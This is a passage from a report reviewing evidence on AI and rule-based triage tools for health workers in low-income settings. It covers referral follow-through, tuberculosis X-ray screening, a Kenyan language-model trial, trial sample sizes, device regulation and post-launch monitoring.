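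In January 2022, WHO asked countries to postpone expanding their use of the drug and to review how they were already using it. Its 2023 guidance again supports using the drug, provided that trained workers give it, the child then goes quickly to a facility, and the facility completes the treatment. The two studies can both be right, because a dose saves a life only if the child gets proper treatment before its effect wears off. Incomplete treatment could also explain some of TIMCI's extra complications, if staff gave a single dose to children who then stayed at home.

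### What helps families get treatment

Free transport helps some families, but it is often not enough. It does not help a mother who lacks permission to go or is afraid of the staff. One Bangladeshi programme offered emergency transport, free hospital care and a travel allowance for the poorest, and 54% of referred newborns reached care. In a Bangladeshi study of severe pneumonia, 81% of caregivers declined referral even though the programme offered help with the journey.

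Companions address more of these problems. In 2017, Maya Health Alliance began sending trained Maya women, called obstetric care navigators, to hospital with referred patients. *Obstetric care navigation* (Austad, Juarez and colleagues, 2019) reports that the navigators arranged ambulances, interpreted, stayed with the woman during labour and challenged disrespectful treatment. If a family refused to go, a navigator visited the home to find out why.

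The share of births in which the woman received hospital or clinic care rose from 24% in the year before the navigators started to 62% in the year after. The study had no control group. The programme also began to arrange routine referrals for conditions such as diabetes, which accounts for part of the rise. Referral completion did not fall as referrals increased, which is encouraging for a programme whose tool will flag more people.

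A follow-up visit can also help. In the Ugandan study of newborns that Kozuki and colleagues reviewed, families who received a reminder visit within 24 hours had 1.7 times the odds of completing the referral. This may be partly because workers found it easier to revisit families who were already likely to go. The figure also includes referrals for vaccination. A phone call would be cheaper, but there is much less evidence that it works by itself. In Guatemala, navigators phone families about appointments, but only as part of a much larger package of support.

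Text messages like those in Jarolimova and colleagues' study could help a programme decide whom to call. Workers in the study received about $0.67 a month for phone credit, and staff knew about each referral soon after it happened. An app could create the same list of referrals automatically whenever the phone had a signal. Someone would still need time to check who had not arrived and to phone or visit them.

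A written referral card costs even less. In Ghana, 73% of mothers saw the card as confirmation that their baby was severely ill, and some thought it would speed up treatment. A card could help when a classifier finds an illness the family cannot see. The worker should explain what the result means and how soon the child needs care, since families in Ecuador who did not understand that a referral was urgent were less likely to complete it.

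A referral also helps only if the hospital can treat the patient. In a small study in Uganda, most caregivers had to buy medicine from a drug shop, and children who went to the health centre were no more likely to improve than those who stayed at home, though the children who stayed at home may have been less ill. Even so, a programme should check that the receiving clinic has drugs and oxygen before it gives workers a tool that will send more patients there.

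Another approach is to shorten or remove the journey. The TIMCI researchers found only one earlier intervention study of oximeters in primary care that measured similar outcomes. Illness and deaths fell in that study, where the facilities could admit children and had solar-powered oxygen. Staff there could treat the children identified by the oximeter on site, whereas most of the children it identified in TIMCI needed to go elsewhere.

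Some treatment can be given at home. In the Bangladeshi study, community health workers gave antibiotic injections to newborns whose families refused referral. Nearly 80% of the sick newborns received treatment at home or in a facility, compared with 34% through referral alone. Researchers have also tried village-based treatment in Lesotho. Home treatment needs workers trained to give it, a steady supply of drugs and return visits to find children who are getting worse. It suits infections that respond to a course of medicine, but a child with dangerously low oxygen still needs an oxygen supply.

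## Whether the tools have improved patients' health

In trials of triage tools, some researchers check only whether the tool read a measurement correctly, and a few follow patients to see whether they recover. This list ranks five common kinds of outcome from the weakest evidence about patients' health to the strongest.

1. Accuracy is how often the tool's output matches an independent test. An accurate tool does nothing for patients if nobody acts on it.
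2. Worker behaviour covers the signs workers check, the drugs they give and the patients they refer. A change can be for the better or the worse.
3. Cases found is the number of people with a confirmed illness whom a programme identifies. Some of them would have gone to a clinic later anyway.
4. Time to treatment covers how many patients start treatment and how soon.
5. Illness and death include whether patients recover, feel better and survive.

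Agreement with health workers, the result Whitehead reports from the Ugandan fever pilot, ranks below accuracy because it involves no independent test.

How well starting treatment or being admitted to hospital indicates better health depends on the illness. Standard drugs cure most people with tuberculosis, so starting treatment is a reasonable substitute for recovery. Hospital admission is a poorer substitute for recovery in children with low blood oxygen, because they may not receive oxygen there. In the TIMCI trial, only one child was recorded as receiving it.

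The table gives the highest-ranked outcome that researchers compared between groups in each trial.

| Place and condition | Tool | User and setting | Highest outcome compared | Did it improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesotho and South Africa, tuberculosis | CAD, with or without a blood test | Mobile X-ray teams, villages and neighbourhoods | Cases found | Unknown, since everyone had CAD |
| Blantyre, Malawi, tuberculosis | CAD and HIV testing | Study staff, city clinic | Deaths and quality of life | Deaths no, quality of life slightly |
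| Zomba, Malawi, tuberculosis in people with HIV | CAD and urine tests | Study staff, hospital | Deaths | No |
| Uganda, tuberculosis | CAD | Mobile X-ray teams, public places | Treatment started | No results yet |
| Kenya, all illnesses | Language model on a remote server | Clinical officers, city clinics | Illness within 14 days | No clear change |
| India and Tanzania, sick children | Pulse oximeter, with or without fixed rules | Clinic staff | Severe complications | No |
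| Cambodia, fever | Fixed rules, oximeter and blood test | Health-centre staff | Antibiotic prescribing | No clear change |
| Guatemala, pregnancy | Checklist and fixed limits | Midwives, home visits | Emergency referrals | More referrals, but not clearly after adjustment |
| Lesotho, high blood pressure | Fixed rules | Community health workers, villages | Blood pressure | Yes |
| Lesotho, diabetes | Fixed rules | Community health workers, villages | Blood sugar | Unclear, too few patients |
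| Mozambique, sick children | Fixed rules, messages and free calls | Community health workers, villages | Illness reported by caregivers | Yes, but the result is doubtful |

In the table, X-ray teams, study staff and clinical officers used the learned models, while community health workers and midwives used software with fixed rules. The table therefore has no evidence on how a learned model on a community health worker's phone affects patients' health.

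### Tuberculosis screening in Lesotho and South Africa

The Xpert sputum test is expensive, so screening programmes aim to use it only on people likely to have tuberculosis. In *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology*, Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a cheap blood test could reduce the number of Xpert tests without missing cases. Between 2022 and 2024 their teams took X-ray equipment to 182 villages in Lesotho and three neighbourhoods in South Africa and screened 20,023 adults, whether or not they had symptoms.

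CAD4TB scored every X-ray, and the researchers compared two rules for deciding who needed an Xpert test.

- Under the CAD-only rule, everyone who scored above a single threshold had the test. The researchers chose the threshold to find about 90% of cases.
- Under the blood-test rule, people with very high scores went straight to Xpert. People with middling scores had a finger-prick test for C-reactive protein, and only those with more than 5 milligrams per litre went on to Xpert. The middling range began at a lower score, chosen to find about 95% of cases.

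The researchers applied both rules to every participant. This design needs fewer people than a trial with separate groups, but it cannot show which rule leads to better health because the same people are on both sides of the comparison.

Among people with complete data, the two rules together found 73 with tuberculosis. The CAD-only rule found 69 of them and the blood-test rule found 60. The blood-test rule therefore found 12.3 percentage points fewer (confidence interval 1.6 to 23.0), which exceeded the ten-point loss the researchers had decided in advance to accept.

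The figure of 69 out of 73 is not a sensitivity of 95%, because people whom neither rule flagged had no sputum test.

The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether CAD finds more cases than ordinary care. It does show that CAD works better alone than with this blood test. The closest evidence on ordinary care is that 46 of the 100 participants with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis by day 56 had no cough, fever, night sweats or weight loss. A programme that tested only people with symptoms would have missed them.

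Of 78 people diagnosed at the first visit, 70 (90%) were on treatment at day 56. Four others had a referral but no treatment, three had no record of a referral, and one refused to go. These losses were far smaller than those in TIMCI, probably because the patients here had a laboratory diagnosis and a study team checked on them.

The larger loss came before the X-ray, because 11,618 of the 32,083 adults in the households (36%) were not at home when the teams came. A better classifier would not have helped these adults. More than half of them were men, who are more likely than women to have tuberculosis.

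### Two older trials in Malawi

Two trials in Malawi included a group without AI. *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021) reports the PROSPECT trial, run at a clinic in Blantyre in 2018 and 2019. The researchers randomly assigned 1,462 adults with a cough to ordinary care, HIV testing, or HIV testing plus a CAD-scored X-ray. An older version of CAD4TB scored the X-rays on a computer at the clinic, without a remote server. Patients whose X-rays scored 45 or more had an Xpert test.

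| | Ordinary care | HIV testing | HIV testing and CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 473 | 492 | 497 |
| Started tuberculosis treatment by day 56 | 5 (1.1%) | 8 (1.6%) | 15 (3.0%) |
| Median wait among those treated | 11 days | 6 days | 1 day |
| Undiagnosed or untreated tuberculosis at day 56 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Deaths by day 56 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Patients in the CAD group started treatment at nearly three times the rate of those in ordinary care (hazard ratio 2.86, confidence interval 1.04 to 7.87), but that comparison combines the effects of CAD and HIV testing. A fairer test of CAD compares the same group with patients who were offered only HIV testing. That hazard ratio was 1.89 (confidence interval 0.80 to 4.46), so the difference could be due to chance.

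The number of people with undiagnosed tuberculosis at day 56 was the same in the CAD group as in the ordinary care group. MacPherson and colleagues suggest that this may be chance, because there were so few cases. They had expected 17% of participants to start tuberculosis treatment, but between 1% and 3% did. The three groups had ten deaths in total, which is also far too few to show whether screening saved lives.

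Quality of life was slightly higher in both intervention groups than in ordinary care, by 0.03 on a scale where 1 is full health. CAD cannot explain this gain, because people who had only HIV testing gained just as much. Better treatment is also unlikely to explain it, because only a few people in each group were newly diagnosed with either disease. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers.

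The CASTLE trial studied much sicker patients, 415 adults with HIV admitted to a hospital in Zomba (Burke, Nyirenda and colleagues, *Enhanced Tuberculosis Diagnosis With Computer-aided Chest X-ray and Urine Lipoarabinomannan in Adults*, 2024). On randomly chosen days, new patients had a CAD-scored X-ray and two urine tests for tuberculosis on top of usual care. On the other days, they had usual care alone, with doctors ordering tests as they saw fit.

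Doctors started tuberculosis treatment in 22.2% of patients on days with extra tests and 11.5% on other days. Almost the same share died within 56 days, 26.1% and 25.0% respectively. Burke and colleagues attribute most of the extra treatment to one of the urine tests, which doctors could already order but did for only 38.5% of patients in usual care. CAD flagged about half of the patients who had an X-ray score, but only seven sputum tests were positive in the whole group. The trial is therefore weak evidence about CAD, and it shows that treating more people does not always reduce deaths.

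### CHASE-TB in Uganda

A third trial, CHASE-TB, covers eight areas around health facilities within 200 km of Kampala. In each area, X-ray teams alternate between screening next to the main health facility and screening in public places where local health staff expect to find the most undiagnosed tuberculosis. The qXR program scores the X-rays in both cases.

*Personnel time requirements for mobile chest X-ray screening for TB* gives the trial's main outcome as the number of people who start tuberculosis treatment in each area. This is a stronger outcome than the number of cases found by screening, because it includes people diagnosed through ordinary care. If screening only found people who would soon have gone to the clinic, the total would hardly change. A costing paper from September 2026, *Resources to implement general population mobile chest x-ray screening for tuberculosis*, describes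 the trial as still under way. The trial will show where to put the X-ray machine, but it will not compare CAD with screening without AI.

### What it costs to find a case

In the Lesotho and South Africa trial, each case cost $5,454 to find with CAD alone and $7,486 with the added blood test. The cost analysis was based on 72 cases found with CAD alone and 60 found with the added blood test, including three people with incomplete blood-test data. Leaving those three out would raise the CAD-only figure to about $5,700.

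The blood test was meant to save money, but screening cost about $22 per person with it and $20 with CAD alone. The blood-test rule sent about 2,770 people for Xpert, compared with about 4,490 under the CAD-only rule. Avoiding those 1,720 Xpert tests took more than 6,600 blood tests and the staff to do them. The blood-test rule also found fewer cases.

Reither and colleagues also estimated the cost of giving everyone an Xpert test, the only comparison without AI. Finding each case would have cost $6,961, about $1,500 more than with CAD alone, but the programme would have found more cases. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so CAD's saving is plausible but uncertain.

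The cost per case depends heavily on how common the illness is, because a programme pays for everyone it screens. The teams in Lesotho and South Africa found about one case for every 278 people. The Manila programme that Carnimeo and colleagues describe found 633 cases among 14,739 people, or one for every 23. If screening in Manila also cost $20 a person, each case would cost less than $500. But that programme had no comparison group, so some of its cases might have been found without it.

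Screening people who already have a cough should also cost less per case. In PROSPECT, adding CAD to HIV testing cost about $16 more per participant and raised the share who started tuberculosis treatment by 1.4 percentage points. That is roughly $1,200 for each additional person treated, although the estimate depends on a difference of only seven people.

MacPherson and colleagues also calculated the cost of each quality-adjusted life year gained, which is equivalent to a year of life in full health. The package with CAD cost $4,620 per quality-adjusted life year, compared with $901 for HIV testing alone. The highest limit the researchers considered was three times Malawi's annual income per person of about $400, and CAD had no chance of meeting it. But they followed patients for only eight weeks, and most of the benefit of curing tuberculosis comes later.

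### The language model trial in Kenya

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested a language model in ordinary consultations in Kenya (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, 52 to use the software and 51 to use the same electronic records without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and followed them for two weeks.

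The software, AI Consult, sent the officer's notes to GPT-4o on a remote server as the officer filled in the record. It then showed a green signal for no problem, yellow for a minor problem or red for a critical one. The officer could follow, change or ignore the advice.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research staff phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family doctors who did not know which group a patient was in judged each reported event.

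Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the software and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with the software (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference could be due to chance.

The odds ratio favours the software although the raw percentages do not, probably because the two groups of officers worked in different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, officers with the software saw 1,088 patients and the others saw 401. At another, the figures were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at the clinics where the software group saw most of its patients, the raw comparison would be biased against the software. The odds ratio adjusts for the clinic and the officer, and the estimate favoured the software at 14 of the 16 clinics.

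Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the software prevented about five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to one more. The software may therefore have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

#### Better notes, similar care

Doctors who reviewed 2,000 consultations rated the notes written with the software higher, with 1.74 times the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan. Officers could copy the software's suggestions into the record, so better notes do not necessarily mean that patients got better care. The Nigerian study raised the same doubt about judging care from written notes.

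Several measures of treatment barely changed. Among patients with a high fever, 76% got antibiotics with the software and 79% without it. The trial also found no clear difference in the use of malaria drugs or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run, but the $0.04 excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system.

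#### Unsafe advice and ignored advice

A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the model's advice as follows.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

About 4% of the advice was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. The officer had ignored some or all of the advice in at least 521 of those, since officers followed it fully in only 195 cases. Officers rejected good advice much more often than the model gave bad advice.

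The review included only red alerts, so it could not count patients for whom the software should have raised an alert but did not. These missed cases are the main danger in triage.

Six patients died and 27 went into hospital during the trial. Independent reviewers did not link any of these events to the software. The events affected 14 patients in the software group and 17 in the other group. Agweyu and colleagues note that the trial was too small to rule out rare harm.

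#### What it means for community health workers offline

The trial's result does not directly apply to a community health worker with an offline phone. Clinical officers in Kenya have a three-year diploma, and these clinics had electronic records, regular audits and feedback on performance. Community health workers have much less training, so good advice could help them more, but they also record fewer findings, which would give a model less information.

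An offline model would also be weaker, because GPT-4o is far larger than any model that fits on a phone. In Ren's test, MAM-AI's answers were potentially harmful in about one case in six. This figure is not directly comparable with the 4% in Kenya, because the test used written cases and different ratings, but it is a reason not to assume an offline model would be as safe.

GPT-4o is now several generations old, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to perform better. Better advice alone would not solve the problem of officers not following it.

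The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency care or immediate referral when they arrived, so it did not test a community health worker's most important triage decision, which is whether a patient needs either one.

### Treatment at home with rule-based support

The clearest health gain in the table comes from Lesotho, where community health workers treated high blood pressure in people's homes. *Lay community health worker-led care with mobile decision support for uncontrolled hypertension* (2026) reports on 547 adults with blood pressure of 140/90 or higher in 103 rural villages. In half of the villages, the worker, guided by software, prescribed a pill combining two blood-pressure drugs and adjusted the dose. In the other half, the worker referred people to a health facility.

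After a year, 58% of people treated at home had blood pressure below 140/90, compared with 48% of those referred. The difference was barely statistically significant (adjusted odds ratio 1.52, confidence interval 1.01 to 2.29). The researchers found no relevant difference in safety.

The trial did not measure strokes or heart attacks, but lowering blood pressure is known to prevent both. The gain cannot be credited to the software alone, because people in the intervention villages got drugs at home while the others had to travel. The result supports the idea that sparing patients the journey can help them more than improving the decision to refer them.

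#### Diabetes

The same project ran a smaller diabetes trial. *Community health worker-led versus facility-based type 2 diabetes care in rural Lesotho* (Gerber, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes its methods more fully. Villagers elected their own community health workers. All the workers had five days of training, and those in the intervention villages had two more. Their tablet software worked offline and showed them when to start the diabetes drug metformin, how to change the dose and when to refer patients. They restocked drugs at monthly meetings at the health facility.

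Workers in the comparison villages used the same tablets, but only to collect data, give lifestyle advice and refer people. The main difference between the groups was therefore whether the worker could provide treatment.

After a year, average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over the past few months, was 6.5% in the villages with home treatment and 7.1% in the others. The adjusted difference was 0.46 points lower with home treatment, with a confidence interval from 1.14 points lower to 0.22 points higher, which is consistent with a useful benefit or with none. The researchers needed 240 people to detect a difference of 0.6 points, but found only 103 who qualified among the 5,785 they screened.

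More people in the intervention villages stayed in treatment, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the blood-sugar result. The community health workers who gave the care also recorded whether people were taking their drugs, whereas study staff who did not provide care measured blood sugar (HbA1c).

#### Mozambique

The inSCALE trial randomly assigned all 12 districts of Inhambane Province to ordinary iCCM or iCCM with added technology. *Improving outcomes for children with malaria, diarrhoea and pneumonia in Mozambique* (Soremekun, Källander and colleagues, 2022) reports that community health workers and their supervisors in the technology group got phones or tablets with a decision-support algorithm, stock tracking, personal messages, free calls and solar chargers. The researchers call the algorithm "basic AI", but it guides the worker through set rules.

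After 18 months, researchers surveyed households about children's illness in the past month. Caregivers reported symptoms of malaria, diarrhoea or pneumonia in 43.7% of children in the districts with the package and 53.5% in the others. Appropriate treatment of sick children was 26% more common with the package. When the researchers pooled this result with that of a sister trial in Uganda, the increase was 15%.

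The fall in illness is hard to explain. Only 15.9% of sick children in the districts with the package went to a community health worker first, and 68% of the workers still had a working phone and app at the end. If workers with the app saw a proportionate share of patients, only about 11% of sick children went first to someone who could use it. Better treatment of this group is unlikely to have caused the 45% fall in diarrhoea among all children that the survey suggests.

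Differences between the districts are a more likely explanation. The two groups reported similar levels of illness before the trial (29.3% and 30.4%), but with only six districts in each, a local outbreak could change the result. An effect on treatment is more believable, because supervising staff at health facilities also received the technology. But the trial does not show how much of the gain in treatment came from the decision rules, because the workers got phones, calls, messages and stock tracking at the same time.

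### What a review of AI triage found

A review published in October 2026 found little safety evidence for triage software that patients use themselves. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) searched for studies published from 2015 to late 2025 that used real patients rather than invented cases. From 2,209 database records and a search of citations, they found four eligible studies, from Finland, Canada, the United States and the Netherlands.

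All four tools in the review used fixed rules or decision trees, not machine learning, so the review cannot show whether a learned classifier is safe. It also excluded tools that only health workers use, so it did not cover the Kenyan trial or the studies of CAD.

Under-triage, in which the tool gives a patient too low an urgency, ranged from 2% to 17.2%, and over-triage from 8% to 29%. The studies defined safe triage so differently that these ranges mean little. The Finnish researchers rated 97.6% of decisions as safe even though their tool under-triaged 17.2% of patients, because they counted many smaller errors as safe. Alamoudi and colleagues pooled three of the studies and estimated that 91% of decisions were safe, but the confidence interval ran from 32% to 99.5%.

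None of the four studies set out to measure harm to patients, so the absence of reported harm is not evidence of safety. None checked whether accuracy differed by age, sex or income. AI triage has nevertheless been used widely. Alamoudi and colleagues note that babyl, a national service in Rwanda, used AI to help triage patients in almost 3.9 million consultations from 2019 to 2023, yet none of the four eligible studies came from Rwanda.

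### How many patients a trial needs

A trial of a triage tool needs a very large number of patients because the outcomes that matter most are rare. A standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the share of patients who have the outcome without the tool, and p₂ is the share who have it with the tool. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive result to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

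The TIMCI researchers expected about 1.1% of children to have severe complications. At that rate, a trial would need about 13,300 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% fall at the 5% significance level. The actual rate among older children in ordinary clinics was 0.1%, and detecting a 30% fall from that rate would take about 148,000 children in each group.

These numbers assume that each patient's result is independent of the others. In most of these trials, researchers randomise clinics, villages or health workers, and patients who share a health worker tend to have similar results. The number of patients therefore has to be larger by a factor called the design effect:

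design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients in each cluster and ρ measures how alike they are. Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per clinical officer and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006.

| Outcome | Rate without the tool | Patients per group to detect a 30% fall | With a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 56 days, hospital patients with HIV in Zomba | 25% | 460 | 690 |
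| Treatment failure, Kenyan clinics | 2% | 7,300 | 10,900 |
| Severe complications, as TIMCI expected | 1.1% | 13,300 | 20,000 |
| Severe complications, as TIMCI found | 0.1% | 148,000 | 222,000 |

The design effect grows with cluster size. With 900 patients in each clinic and the same ρ, it would be about 6. The real figure would probably be lower, because patients in a cluster are usually less alike on rare outcomes. Adding clinics still increases statistical power more than adding patients at the same clinics.

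The Kenyan researchers designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, but their best estimate of the effect was much smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting that smaller effect, the trial would have needed about 40,000 patients, more than four times as many as it enrolled. For hospital admission or death, independent academics estimated by simulation that it would have needed more than 100,000, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

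Trials can enroll fewer people if the patients are sicker, because sicker patients have more bad outcomes. A trial in Zomba would need only about 460 people per group to detect a 30% fall in deaths. CASTLE had about 207 per group, so its result is consistent with a fall in deaths of up to 28% (hazard ratio 1.05, confidence interval 0.72 to 1.53). But results from hospital patients may not apply to patients in a village.

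Trials can also measure a common outcome. Nearly half of the people referred for high blood pressure in Lesotho reached the target, so a trial of 547 people could detect a ten-percentage-point difference. This works for long-term conditions with a good measurement, but no such measurement exists for a child who might have severe pneumonia.

The remaining option is to rely on evidence that the treatment works and measure only whether the tool gets it to more patients. A trial of a classifier for childhood pneumonia could count how many severely ill children receive oxygen and complete their antibiotics, without waiting for enough deaths to detect a difference in mortality. This approach fails if patients get less than the full treatment tested in earlier trials, as may have happened with rectal artesunate. Such a trial should therefore follow patients until they finish treatment.

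## Approval, monitoring after launch, and cost

Few trials are large enough to show whether a triage tool saves lives, so health programmes usually have to choose a tool without that evidence. They depend on a regulator's check before launch and on their own monitoring afterwards.

### Who approves a triage tool

WHO publishes guidance on AI in health but leaves licensing to national regulators. According to PATH's *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), WHO's 2023 guidance calls for evaluation throughout a tool's life, explainable output and clear accountability. These principles bind developers only where a country writes them into its own rules. Rwanda has done so in its FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025), which also allow a shorter review for software that WHO or a recognised foreign regulator has already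 cleared.

India regulates medical software under its Medical Devices Rules of 2017. The *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026) from CDSCO, the national drug and device regulator, explains how the rules apply. National Law Review's *From Code to Compliance* (2026) dates the final version of the guidance to 21 July. Software that looks for illness in X-rays counts as a medical device, as does an AI tool that triages possible cancers.

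India and Rwanda classify standalone software with the same grid. The letters are India's risk classes and the numerals are Rwanda's categories; D and IV are the strictest.

| Patient's condition | Software that treats or diagnoses | Software that guides the next step | Software that only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | D / IV | C / III | B / II |
| Serious | C / III | B / II | A / I |
| Not serious | B / II | A / I | A / I |

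A tool that flags severe pneumonia in young children probably belongs in the top row. In India, its column depends on how the maker describes it. CDSCO puts software that "triages" in the middle column and software that "screens" for or "detects" a disease in the strictest one, although a community health worker might use both in the same way. CDSCO may also treat a serious condition as critical if people without clinical training use the software without specialist support, as happens on many home visits.

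In India, class C and D devices need a licence from the national regulator. Even a pilot needs a test licence, and a tool with no approved equivalent needs permission for a clinical study. Rwanda FDA aims to decide on a new application within nine months, and registration lasts five years. Its guidelines give 11 December 2025 as their effective date, but the posted copy has blank signature lines and a placeholder for the document number, so a developer should confirm that they are in force.

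Kenya's position is less clear. On 16 April, *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) described the Pharmacy and Poisons Board's guideline on medical software as a draft. The Star (2026) reported on 22 April that the board had published the guideline, which requires makers to prove that their software is safe and accurate before selling it. *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) reported on 6 May that the board was still drafting rules for AI tools, which may be separate from the guideline.

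South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, has legal power over all medical devices but had not begun to register them by October 2025, according to Spotlight's *Medical devices aren’t regulated in SA, but that is set to change* (2025) and a review of that year on the legal site Mondaq. SAHPRA's *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) sets out what the agency expects of AI devices, including, according to PATH's summary, evidence of benefit in local patients and monitoring after sale. But Dhai notes in a journal editorial that SAHPRA has yet to develop a formal pathway for these devices, so a maker may have to hold evidence that no regulator reviews before the tool reaches patients.

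### Tools that fall outside the rules

India's rules exclude software for general wellness, training, messaging and simple record-keeping, and Kenya's guideline excludes most exercise, sleep and diet apps. Software is covered if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, even if it follows fixed rules instead of using a learned model.

Under that test, a general chatbot whose maker does not offer it for medical use probably falls outside the rules, even if a health worker asks it whether to refer a feverish child. Much of the AI that community health workers already use on their own phones is of this kind. Choosing an approved tool doesn't close this regulatory gap, so a programme also needs a rule for when workers may consult a chatbot.

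### Who answers for a missed case

Device rules place most duties on the manufacturer or licence holder. According to Dhai, SAHPRA holds the manufacturer accountable for any new risk the AI introduces. CDSCO asks manufacturers to state how much responsibility for clinical decisions stays with healthcare professionals, wording that fits a doctor better than a volunteer with a week's training.

None of these documents specifies who compensates a family when a volunteer follows the tool and leaves a severely ill child at home. This depends on each country's general law on negligence and on who supervises the volunteer. PATH reports that pilots in Rwanda also raised the question of who is accountable when AI advice conflicts with the national referral protocol.

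A programme can reduce uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before launch, who is responsible for what. The maker could be responsible if the tool performs worse than its approved description, and the programme for the threshold, the training and the choice of users. A volunteer who used the tool as trained and referred every child with a danger sign should not be blamed. Volunteers who fear punishment are also less likely to report missed cases, which the programme needs to know about.

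### Why missed cases stay hidden

Confirming tests reveal false alarms within days, but patients the tool misses go home untested, which causes verification bias. If these patients later reach a hospital, staff there may not know that anyone used the tool.

Offline devices delay monitoring. In the Guatemalan Doppler project, recordings reached the team once a month. Staff in the office also can't tell a broken phone from a working phone without a signal, because neither sends data.

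CDSCO and Rwanda FDA both require makers to monitor for drift, a loss of accuracy over time as patients, equipment or practice change. Rwanda FDA suggests tracking negative predictive value, among other measures. Calculating it requires testing some people the tool did not flag, and makers seldom have access to hospital records, so the health ministry or the programme has to do part of the monitoring.

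### A monitoring scheme, step by step

Before launch, the programme fixes the model version, the threshold and the approved phones or sensors. It records these details and the visit date with every result. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether a run of missed cases came from one version, one device or one district.

#### Testing a random sample of unflagged patients

The app should choose the sample itself by drawing a random number whenever it does not flag a patient. This works offline and stops workers from choosing the people who are easiest to test. Selected patients get the same confirming test as flagged patients.

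Sung and colleagues' tuberculosis screening in Uganda provides realistic numbers for working out the sample size. They assumed either that 0.1% of the people the software did not flag were ill, in which case it found about 90% of cases, or that 0.3% were, in which case it found about 74%. Suppose the programme wants a sample large enough to distinguish between these two assumptions.

The expected number of cases in the sample is λ = n × r, where n is the number of people tested and r is the share who are ill. The chance of finding c cases or fewer is

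P = e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^c/c!)

With 3,100 people tested, the expected count (λ) is 3.1 at the lower rate and 9.3 at the higher one. The programme can decide in advance how to respond.

| Cases found among 3,100 | Response | Chance if the tool finds 90% of cases | Chance if it finds 74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Carry on | 80% | 5% |
| 5 to 8 | Lower the threshold and sample again | 20% | 37% |
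| 9 or more | Stop relying on the tool | Under 1% | 58% |

Some people cannot produce sputum. In Uganda, about 81% of flagged people had a valid test result. At that rate, the app would need to select about 3,850 unflagged people, or one in 11. A small programme would need nearly as many, because the number depends mainly on how rare missed cases are. Such a programme would have to pool results with other districts or collect them over several years.

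The confirming test, Xpert, can also be wrong. In Scott and colleagues' South African calculation, it gave a false positive for about 2% of people without tuberculosis. At that rate, the sample would produce about 62 false positives alongside three real cases, so every positive result needs a second test, such as growing the bacteria in a laboratory. Xpert also misses some cases, so even a confirmed count is probably too low.

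Finding the cases a tool misses is much easier when there is a cheap reference test. If a tool predicts low blood oxygen from a child's cough, the worker can check every unflagged child with a pulse oximeter, without sampling. Pneumonia has no such test, so a clinician would have to re-examine a sample of unflagged children soon after the visit.

#### Tracking the flag rate

Even without confirming test results, a team can monitor the share of patients flagged. If it normally flags 25% of people and one X-ray machine screens 400 in a month, that machine's rate should vary by chance only between about 18% and 32% nearly every month. These limits are three standard errors either side of 25%, where the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 400), or 2.2 percentage points. A fall to 15% should prompt someone to check the machine, the software version and the people it screened.

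A community health worker who sees 16 children a month produces too few flags to monitor the flag rate on a single phone. Pooling data from 200 such workers in a district gives 3,200 visits a month. If the usual flag rate is 5%, the district's control limits are about 3.8% and 6.2%.

The programme should sort results by visit date and count the phones that have not reported. If 40 of 200 phones have not reported, the district's rate covers only the other 160. A change in the rate is only a reason to investigate, because a malaria season or a move to a poorer neighbourhood can also cause one. The rate can also stay steady while the tool flags the wrong people.

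#### Tracing deaths and late admissions

Each month, a reviewer should compare hospital admissions and known deaths with the tool's records from the week before each admission or death. For each match, the reviewer checks whether the worker used the tool, what it showed, whether the recording was usable, and whether the worker noticed a danger sign. These checks help distinguish model errors from ignored flags and failed referrals. The review will miss children who die at home unless workers also report deaths in their villages.

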